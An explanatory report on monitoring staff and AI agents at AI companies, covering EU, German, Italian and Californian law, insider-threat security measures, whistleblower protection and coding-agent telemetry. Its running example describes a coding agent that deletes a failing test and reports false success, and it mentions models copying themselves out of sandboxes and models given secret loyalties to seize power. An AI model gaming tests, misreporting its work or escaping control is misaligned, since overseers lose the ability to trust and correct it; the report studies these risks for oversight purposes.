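An AI company might hope to avoid these rules by replacing names with codes. The EU Court of Justice considered when this is enough in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to the names. Several of the people who had commented complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

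The Court decided three points that matter for logs:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it. There is no need to investigate separately what the comment is used for or what effect it has.
- Coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone. They were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. For Deloitte, it depended on whether the firm could reasonably have identified the authors, including by combining the comments with other information.
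- An organisation must tell people who will receive their data when it collects the data, and its own ability to identify them is what counts. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could never have identified anyone.

The dispute arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

If the company replaces Brandt's name with "D-4827" in the log and another of its departments holds the key, the log is still personal data and the company must still obey the GDPR, although the code counts in its favour as a safeguard. If the company sends coded logs to an outside laboratory, the laboratory may be free of GDPR duties, provided it can't work out who D-4827 is from the times, file names and style of the prompts. The company would still have to tell Brandt about the laboratory. The point about opinions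 would apply to a prompt in which Brandt called a colleague's design hopeless. It is less clear whether "The date test is failing" is an opinion, but the rest of the log identifies Brandt anyway.

### Co-determination in Germany

German law gives employees a say before monitoring begins through works councils, which employees elect to represent them. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives a works council a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

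The Federal Labour Court has held since the 1970s that a device is "designed" to monitor employees if it is objectively suitable for monitoring them, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. An AI company therefore cannot avoid the rule by arguing that it designed its logs to catch faulty agents. In 2018, in a case about recording attendance in an Excel spreadsheet, the court confirmed that everyday software is not exempt. A system that stores Brandt's name, prompts and working times clearly meets the test.

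The company needs the works council's agreement. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. If the company goes ahead without an agreement, the works council can ask a court to stop it. Because the rule depends on what the tool can do, the works council doesn't have to guess the manager's motives or wait until someone gets a bad appraisal before acting.

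But co-determination is not a test of whether monitoring is good or bad. A works council could agree to let managers read the logs, or withhold agreement to a harmless safety tool to win concessions on something else. The EU Court of Justice also made clear in *K GmbH* (December 2024) that a works agreement can't authorise data use that the GDPR forbids. Where employees have not elected a works council, nobody can exercise the right.

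In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court applied this law to ChatGPT. A medical technology group had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work, and had published guidelines on their use. Staff opened the tools in a web browser with private accounts and paid any costs themselves. The group's works council asked for an urgent order to block the tools and withdraw the guidelines.

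The court refused. It accepted that the maker of ChatGPT might record what employees did, but the employer couldn't see those records and so couldn't use them to monitor anyone. The browser stored information that the employer could access, but the works council had already agreed to the use of browsers. The guidelines also required staff to say when they had used AI, but this didn't count as monitoring by a technical device because staff reported it themselves.

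This was one court's decision in urgent proceedings, so it doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning suggests that a company account with an administrator's view of usage would have led to the opposite result. The ruling is also hard to apply to an AI company, which may be both the employer and the maker of the tool. If Brandt used a private account on the company's own chatbot, the company would hold the records as the supplier. A works council could argue that the company's ability to look at them is enough, while the company would argue that strict internal barriers prevent it from accessing them as an employer.

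### Remote monitoring in Italy

Italy has a similar but more permissive rule. Article 4 of the 1970 Workers' Statute, which took its present form in 2015, covers cameras and other equipment that can monitor workers remotely. An employer may use them only for organisational or production needs, workplace safety, or the protection of company property. The employer must first reach an agreement with union representatives or, failing that, get permission from the labour inspectorate.

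The second paragraph exempts tools that workers use to do their jobs, and systems that record when people enter and leave. Brandt's coding agent is clearly such a tool, but the exemption is much less likely to cover a central archive of everything Brandt has asked the agent.

The Italian data-protection authority has also addressed email metadata, the details such as sender, recipient, time and size that mail servers keep even when nobody stores the text. In December 2023, it advised employers to keep this metadata for no more than seven days, or slightly longer in special cases. After employers objected that they needed it for security, the authority held a consultation and, in June 2024, raised the general limit to 21 days. An employer that keeps metadata for longer must be able to show a specific technical need or follow the procedure for remote monitoring in Article 4. The authority reasoned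 that although a short record helps the email system work, a long one allows the employer to reconstruct what people have been doing.

In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000, partly because it had kept employees' email metadata for 90 days and their browsing records for a year without the necessary union agreement. The 21-day limit on keeping metadata without an agreement applies to email, not to logs of coding agents. But by the same reasoning, a company that archives prompts and working times for months should expect to need an agreement. This could conflict with Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. The article makes an exception for data-protection law, which leaves some room to reconcile the two, but a company would be wise to get the agreement first.

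The third paragraph of Article 4 allows employers to use lawfully collected information for all purposes connected with the employment relationship, including discipline, as long as they have properly informed the worker and comply with data-protection law. A German works agreement can keep the logs away from managers, but in Italy, once the system is lawful, a clear notice may be enough to give managers access, unless the union has negotiated stricter terms or the use fails the GDPR's tests.

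### Federal and Californian law in the United States

No US federal statute sets general limits on how a private employer may monitor staff on its own systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting others' communications, but its exceptions for consent and for the owner of a communications system cover most workplace logging. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and conditions, so an employer can't use logs to spy on a union campaign. In 2022 the chief lawyer of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed that monitoring be presumed unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would discourage employees from acting together. A successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Some states require notice, including New York, where employers must tell new employees in writing if they monitor email, telephone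 or internet use.

California has gone further. Its consumer privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023. Larger companies must tell staff what data they collect and why, and may use it only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to a disclosed purpose. From January 2027, regulations under that law also give employees some rights when technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal.

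On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which will apply from 1 July 2027. It covers automated decision systems, defined as software that uses methods such as statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially affects people. The definition excludes plain databases. Employers may not use such a system to break employment or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion or disability, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it. Nor may they rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it primarily, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must give the employee a written notice with the decision. The employee can then ask for a description of the data the system used.

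Suppose a system gives Brandt a low score because it counts the agent's failed attempts as Brandt's, and the company wants to dismiss Brandt. A careful human reviewer would see in the log that the agent had cheated and conclude that the score was misleading. Under SB 947 the company could not then use the score for the dismissal. But the law allows the reviewer to corroborate the score with the same data that produced it, so a careless reviewer could confirm the mistake by looking at the same failed attempts. These safeguards don't apply if a manager reads the log and reaches a conclusion without a score, or if Brandt only loses a promotion.

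CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) records how legislators narrowed the bill. An early version required notice whenever a system had assisted in a decision, entitled workers to a copy of up to twelve months of their data, and allowed them to sue. The final law requires notice only when the employer "primarily relied upon" the system, entitles workers to a description of their data instead of a copy, and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is trivial compared with an AI engineer's salary. One provision helps employees. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

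Newsom signed AB 1883 the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), it forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to infer emotions or collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). It expressly does not restrict other workplace surveillance tools. Earlier versions would also have restricted facial recognition and stopped employers from inferring traits such as religion or disability. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance of employees* (2026).

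ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data, but the final text has no such limit. The ban may therefore reach further than the European one and cover software that detects anger in typed prompts. This could also affect system monitoring. For example, a safety reviewer might use AI to find sessions in which the user sounds annoyed, because annoyance often means that an agent has just failed. The reviewer has no interest in the users' feelings, but the tool would still be recognising an emotional state from employees' messages. The law does not prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety", and courts may have to decide whether that includes checking an AI agent.

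Both laws make an exception for work on defence or national security if the employer needs the system in order to comply with a federal statute, regulation or contract. An AI company with military customers could try to rely on the exception, but only for the operations that the federal requirement covers.

### Employers' objections and unions' support

Employers mainly object that these rules apply to too much ordinary software. German employers' associations have long wanted to limit co-determination to tools that the employer intends to use for monitoring. They point out that almost every modern program records what its users do, so a company may have to negotiate over products that nobody would call surveillance. This is a serious burden for an AI company that changes its coding agents every few weeks. Unions reply that an employer's intentions can change at any time and that a works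 council has no way to inspect them. Their reply is convincing where logs contain names and managers could open them, but weaker for a tool that gives the employer only totals for large groups.

In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom accepted a version of the employers' argument and vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work. HR Dive quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The narrower SB 947 addresses much of that objection, but the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) also objected that SB 947 regulates low-risk uses. The bureau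 described AB 1883 as a severe restraint on productivity monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the final text, since it allows such monitoring unless AI infers emotions or collects neural data.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored both laws, welcomed them as a way to keep humans in control and limit surveillance, but its president, Lorena Gonzalez, called them a beginning. *AB 1883* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier and broader version of the bill, argues for going further because people should not have to trade their privacy for a job, and cheap technology has made it much easier for employers to build detailed files on their staff. SB 947 does little about that, because it doesn't restrict what a company collects or who reads it.

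### The deleted test under each law

The table assumes that the company keeps Brandt's log with the name attached, and that nobody suspects Brandt of a crime.

| Law | Safety reviewer investigates the agent | Manager uses the log to rate Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No duty to log an ordinary coding agent | High-risk if an AI tool does the rating, with duties from 2 December 2027; no rules for a spreadsheet |
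| GDPR | Lawful if necessary, proportionate and open | Probably incompatible with the original purpose; hard to justify even as a declared one |
| Germany | Works council must agree to the logging | Works council must agree, and can insist on a ban |
| Italy | Probably needs a union agreement or official permission | Possible if the log is lawful, Brandt knew, and the use passes the GDPR's tests |
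| US federal law | No general limit | No general limit |
| California | Allowed with notice, but AI may not infer emotions | Allowed with notice; SB 947 bans a few uses of automated scores, and requires a human check only if the company relies mainly on one to discipline or dismiss |

In Germany, whether an employer may record an employee's keystrokes can depend on whether it already has a specific suspicion of wrongdoing. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of a web developer whose employer had installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The employer had told staff that it would log their use of its systems. It dismissed the developer after the recordings showed that he had done private work in office hours. The court refused to let the employer use the recordings, because the employer had started recording without any specific suspicion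 of a crime or serious breach of duty. With such a suspicion, it might have been allowed to. If a German AI company finds that a large part of a valuable model was copied from Brandt's account, it may therefore investigate Brandt, but it can't record everyone's keystrokes in advance in case something like that happens.

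## Safety and security rules that call for watching staff

Unlike the German rule on recording keystrokes, some AI safety and security rules call for a company to check certain employees even when no one suspects them. The main reason is to protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't get the copy back.

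### Background checks and sandboxes in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers companies one way to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce those duties from 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the chapter may shape expectations outside Europe too.

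The Code's appendix on insider threats, available online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four measures:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to an unreleased model's weights or to the systems that control such access
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, to stop a model from copying itself out
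- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

The appendix counts theft or sabotage by a model as an insider threat, much as Apollo Research's memorandum does. Only the background checks single out individuals, and they concern a person's past more than their daily work. A sandbox contains a model without recording anything about Brandt. A check of the training data can reveal tampering by an engineer, an outsider or an agent.

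Another appendix says a company should carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing" to find out whether its defences against insiders work. The Code doesn't explain what this involves. In police forces it usually means staging an opportunity to break the rules, such as handing in a wallet full of cash, and watching what the officer does. An AI company could leave a password where Brandt will find it, much as researchers stage opportunities for a model to misbehave.

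A company could also test its defences by giving outside specialists an employee's login and seeing how far they get, which avoids tempting anyone. The Code lets companies replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so such a test might well be enough.

The Code doesn't override other EU law. Article 10 of the GDPR lets an employer handle criminal records only under official control or where a law specifically permits it, so a background check that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another. The Code also recommends software that detects suspicious activity on all of a company's networks and devices, which would include every engineer's laptop. In Germany, the works council would have a say in the use of such software.

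### RAND's security levels

Many of the Code's measures resemble those in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). The report draws partly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies. It describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a company could probably keep out, from amateurs at level 1 to the most important operations of the most capable states at level 5. The levels first cover insiders at level 3, alongside criminal gangs, even though RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2.

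At level 3, the company checks the background of every employee. It screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems "extensively" every six months, and tells staff that it monitors all interactions with the weights, partly as a deterrent. It also trains employees to report suspicious behaviour. RAND supports this by citing a US defence department report, which found that people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but the figure doesn't measure how often people notice equally worrying behaviour in colleagues who never steal anything. Level 4 adds an "advanced" insider-threat programme and occasional integrity tests.

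Much of level 3, however, limits what anyone can do, so the company doesn't have to judge who is trustworthy. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. No more than 20 people can copy the weights, and no more than 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network. Another option is to let researchers run any code on the weights but restrict how much data can leave the machine.

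RAND gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher. Some leading models were already 1,000 gigabytes or larger in 2024. If researchers used their whole quotas for theft, stealing 1,000 gigabytes would take one researcher about 83 years, or 50 researchers working together 20 months. But a thief may not need every digit of every weight, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full model. That would cut the time for 50 researchers to two months.

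The quota applies equally to Brandt, to an outsider with Brandt's password, and to an agent running under Brandt's account. The company can enforce it by counting the data that leaves, without studying anyone's habits. But the quota slows legitimate work, and many popular tools for debugging models need full access to the weights. The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

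AI companies have taken up this way of thinking, but their public commitments cover attackers in more detail than staff monitoring. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's October 2023 promise to keep investing in "insider threat safeguards". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, is a sample policy for a hypothetical company and draws mainly on the EU Code.

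Anthropic was unusually explicit about what its security standard did not cover. In May 2025 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the standard for its most capable model at the time no longer had to withstand "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the model's weights. These employees are the best placed to steal a model and the hardest to stop without seriously hindering their work.

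### Protecting what researchers know

A company can lock its model weights on a few servers, but an engineer can remember an idea for training models more cheaply and explain it to a friend or take it to a new job. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to such knowledge, and its measures reach much further into employees' lives than those for protecting weights.

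| Level | Measures aimed at staff |
|---|---|
| 2 | Security training, formal exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Screening of new hires, spot checks of desks and devices, software that learns each user's normal behaviour |
| 4 | Review of communications, travel approval, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Government-style security clearance, no remote work on the protected ideas, possibly living on site |

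The behaviour software at level 3 profiles how each person and each automated account normally uses the company's systems, and raises an alert when that use changes. It might flag an engineer who starts opening files from another team's project. It might also flag Brandt's coding agent for reading 3,000 files overnight under Brandt's account, even if Brandt's own habits hadn't changed.

At level 4, a security team combines the content of staff messages with records of when people enter buildings, where they travel and whom they meet. The company may also set "canary traps", in which it gives people slightly different versions of a secret document. If one version turns up outside the company, the differences point to the person or team that leaked it.

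Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably need to protect a given secret from a given attacker, and leave the company to decide whether that protection is worth it. They do not recommend that every AI company adopt all these measures. The experts they consulted agreed that staff are a central risk. They mostly accepted that strong measures may be necessary and that such measures do real damage to productivity and culture, but disagreed about when the benefit outweighs the damage.

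The rules' main alternative to watching people is to limit what each employee knows. At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with those who need it. At higher levels, the company formally separates projects so that no single employee can give away everything. This also makes it harder to combine ideas from different projects, which researchers often need to do.

### Theft, sabotage and hidden loyalties

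Staff sometimes steal confidential technology. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and set up another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

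In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026).

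On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, 2026).

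Google was strikingly slow to notice a crude theft. According to the 2024 indictment, Google already had software that monitored data leaving its network. Ding allegedly got around it by pasting text into a note-taking app, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those. A colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. In December 2023 Google noticed that he had uploaded more files. Later that month it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It then searched its stored network records and found the earlier uploads.

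Google's routine monitoring missed Ding's uploads for more than a year, but its records were very useful once it had a specific reason to look at him. Better software might have caught the uploads sooner. Limits on access to model weights would not have helped, because Ding took documents about infrastructure, not a model.

Staff can also damage a model or change how it behaves. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's model. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. It promised to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review and to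 have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Users noticed Grok's behaviour within hours, but a more careful insider might hide the change. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe "secret loyalties", where a model appears to serve its users but secretly works for one person. Models that help to train their successors could pass the loyalty on. Someone might eventually use such models to seize power, particularly if the models ran much of an army or government.

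The risk that someone will give a model a hidden loyalty is a strong argument for controls on AI companies, but a weaker one for having managers monitor engineers, because the head of the company could be the one who does it. An insider-risk programme is unlikely to investigate the chief executive if it reports to them. A rule that nobody can change a model alone applies to everyone, and independent testers can look for hidden loyalties in the model itself. Checks on people still have some use, since two conspirators could approve each other's changes, but these checks have to include the company's leaders.

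### Two offenders among 2,000 staff

Even a very good test for disloyal employees will mostly flag loyal ones, because there are so many more of them. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are stealing secrets, and its software flags 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The software would flag about 20 loyal employees and at most two thieves.

- True alerts: 90% of 2 is 1.8, or about 2.
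- False alerts: 1% of 1,998 is about 20.

The software flags about 22 people at the company, 20 of whom have done nothing wrong. Although it correctly clears 99% of innocent people, someone it flags has only about a one in twelve chance of being a thief. If the company has no thieves, every alert is false.

Behaviour software also runs all the time. If it made a fresh set of errors every month, it would raise about 240 false alerts in a year and flag about one in nine innocent employees at least once. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who work at night or have just changed projects, so fewer employees would come under suspicion but each would suffer more. The 90% is also a guess that no company could easily check, since it would need many known thieves to test the software on.

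The company can improve the odds by giving everyone it flags a second check that looks for different evidence, or by limiting the first check to people who could do the most harm. The table assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently.

| Check | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 staff, once | 1.8 | 20 |
| All 2,000, then a second check on anyone flagged | 1.6 | 0.2 |
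| Only the 50 people with direct access to weights, if both thieves are among them | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| The same 50, if neither thief is among them | 0 | 0.5 |

The second check looks best but is the hardest to achieve. If an investigator looks again at the same unusual working hours, the errors aren't independent and many of the 20 will remain under suspicion. For an independent check, the investigator could compare the files someone opened with the work their manager had assigned, or ask the person about them. In the third row, limiting access to the weights appears to help in two ways, because fewer people could steal them and fewer innocent people would be investigated. The fourth row shows the position the company would have been in with Ding, whose theft didn't involve weights.

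Monitoring can still be useful. Twenty-two short, discreet enquiries may be justified to catch two thieves, but 22 suspensions, or notes in 22 personnel files, would not be.

### Thieves and whistleblowers

The tools that security teams use to catch employees stealing files can also identify whistleblowers. Suppose Brandt, an engineer, discovers that the company has hidden the result of a dangerous test, and sends the document to a regulator. The security team sees an engineer open a file unrelated to their usual work, copy it and send it outside the company, just as it would if Brandt were selling the file to a rival. If the document contains a canary trap, the team may learn that Brandt leaked it, but not whether Brandt was right to do so.

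US trade-secret law distinguishes the two cases by who receives the secret and why. The chapter of the federal criminal code used to prosecute Ding also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Applying Nissenbaum's theory of privacy would give a similar result. But the protection is narrow, because many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal.

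It can be hard to tell a security risk from a critic, as OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows. Aschenbrenner has said that he received a formal warning after sharing with board members a memo he had written, which called the company's protection against theft by foreign spies inadequate. He says OpenAI then dismissed him for leaking, chiefly because he had sent a document about safety and security to three outside researchers. OpenAI has disputed his account and denied that raising concerns led to his departure.

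Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act protects some whistleblowers at companies that train the largest models. Their company may not punish them for reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate, and it may not use a contract to stop them. The protection applies if they reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

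SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety reviewer who reads Brandt's log would probably qualify, but Brandt probably wouldn't. Brandt could still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a suspected breach of the law, but not to report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 doesn't protect any employee for going to a journalist.

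SB 53 also requires the larger companies to let covered employees report anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee who reported every month and normally inform senior officers and directors every quarter. But the act does not stop a company from recording which employees open which documents. If an anonymous report concerned a test result that only three people had read, the company could probably guess who sent it. To keep the report anonymous, the company would have to stop its security team from using those records to identify the sender.

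The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee punished for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The bill would also protect people who report security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal AI technology.

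The Code's drafters asked the European Commission to set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, allowing anonymous communication. The Commission opened one in November 2025, and EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An engineer can use the channel from a private phone, which the company's software doesn't monitor. Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* (2025) notes that the Code's examples of a healthy attitude to risk include internal reporting channels that staff actually use.

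Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place whistleblower protection at level 2, below the measures for watching staff, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. A company that followed their scheme would therefore protect whistleblowers before it started analysing people's behaviour. But the protection they describe covers only "security concerns", including abuses by insiders. An engineer who thinks a well-guarded model is itself dangerous would need broader protection.

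### International limits on AI research

Some people who consider advanced AI too dangerous to build want governments to agree on limits. The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and bring all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

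The draft also covers individual researchers. It would outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, even without a large training run. Inspectors can't detect such research by counting chips, so the proposed checks include interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

Critics fear that this would lead to far more intrusive surveillance. Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that an indefinite worldwide halt would need a powerful global authority, whose controls would have to tighten as chips and methods improved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can prevent any small group from destroying civilisation. Bostrom was exploring how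 civilisation could survive technologies that make mass destruction easy, and did not propose such a system for AI.

Supporters of limits reply that inspectors can focus on chips and data centres. Very few manufacturers make the most advanced AI chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how such checks might work. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was training. The company would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched it. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could train a model on undeclared hardware. The method is meant to reveal whether a company has broken the rules on training without exposing its models or data, and without watching its engineers.

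This is a good answer for a ban on large training runs, but it becomes less convincing as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years, and a run at the proposed limit of 10^24 calculations would achieve what had previously taken 2.3 × 10^25. Governments would have to either keep lowering the limit, which would bring more ordinary computing under inspection, or slow the research that improves the methods. Scher and colleagues want to restrict that research for this reason.

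Governments could slow research without watching individual researchers. New training methods usually have to be tested on many chips before anyone knows whether they work, so limits on computing power would slow research too. Governments could also ask institutions to declare their research programmes, as many states already declare their nuclear fuel research to the International Atomic Energy Agency. These measures would detect research at a laboratory more easily than research by a few people with a good idea and a small number of chips. To find such a group, inspectors would depend heavily on colleagues who were willing to report it and could do so without being identified by their employers.

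## What coding-agent tools record about their users

Whether an employer can recognise someone in a coding agent's logs depends largely on the tool and how the company's administrators have set it up. The makers of these tools publish lists of the fields that customers can collect. An AI company whose staff use its own agent could record more, because it also runs the agent's servers.

### Claude Code's export

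Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send data about its use to a customer's own servers through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for collecting data from running software. As of 25 November 2026, this export is off until the customer turns it on. An administrator can turn it on for all engineers at once and fix where the data go. Before version 2.1.217, engineers could still divert some of the data by changing a setting on their own machines.

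According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, as of 21 September 2026, the exported data include session and account identifiers and, if the engineer has signed in with a Claude account, their email address. The customer can leave the session and account identifiers out of its usage figures, but it can remove the email address only after the data arrive.

By default, the export leaves out what the engineer and the agent wrote, as well as the commands the agent ran. If Brandt's agent had used typed commands to run the tests and delete the file, the export would look roughly like this:

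| Field in Brandt's log | What Claude Code exports by default |
|---|---|
| Engineer's identity | Email address and account identifier |
| Time | Time of every event |
| Instruction | Length: 40 characters |
| Agent's actions | Command (failed); edit (succeeded); command (failed); command (succeeded) |
| Result | Length: 22 characters |

The safety reviewer would learn almost nothing from this record, because the last command, which deleted the test, looks the same as a test run that finally passed. Brandt's manager would have nearly everything needed to monitor Brandt's work. The default settings protect what engineers write, which may include passwords or private remarks, but they suit monitoring developers better than monitoring AI systems.

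The customer can change this with Claude Code's separate switches for recording instructions, answers and command details. A company could turn on answers and command details, leave instructions off and delete the email addresses. The reviewer would then see the deleted test and the false message, but not whether Brandt had asked for the deletion. But turning on instructions also turns on answers unless the customer has set answers separately, and another switch exports the whole conversation.

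Some of the exported figures describe the engineer more directly. Claude Code counts seconds of active use, separating the engineer's time at the keyboard from the agent's working time. It also counts accepted and rejected edits and records whether a person or an automatic setting made each choice. An optional feature, still in testing, measures how long the agent waited for permission. A company can use these figures to judge whether its permission requests work as a safeguard, but it can also sort them by email address to see which engineers approve requests fastest.

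Anthropic suggests using the export for both kinds of monitoring. It recommends looking for tools that often fail and tracing security problems, and also setting alerts for "high session volume from specific users" and tracking costs by individual. In late 2026 it added a field that identifies which subagent, or helper agent, caused an event, which helps a reviewer but gives a manager no new information about Brandt.

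Anthropic has a similar export for Cowork, its agent for general office work. *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that Cowork sends nothing until an administrator sets a destination, but then includes email addresses regardless of the customer's settings for text. Customers can also get records through Anthropic's Compliance API, a separate service that covers Claude Code and links every session to a user. A company that deletes email addresses from one set of data may still have them in the other.

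### GitHub Copilot's usage reports

GitHub's Copilot combines code completion, a chat assistant and coding agents. GitHub introduced its current usage reports on 28 October 2025 and left them off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics dashboard and API in public preview* (2025). Customers still had to enable them in July 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

For each user and day, as of April 2026, GitHub's reports give the username and the number of prompts sent, suggestions accepted and lines of code added or deleted. They also show whether the person used chat or an agent that day, but they do not include the user's instructions. The dashboards mostly display totals for the whole organisation. Customers can download figures for named users or fetch them through an API, which lets one program request data from another.

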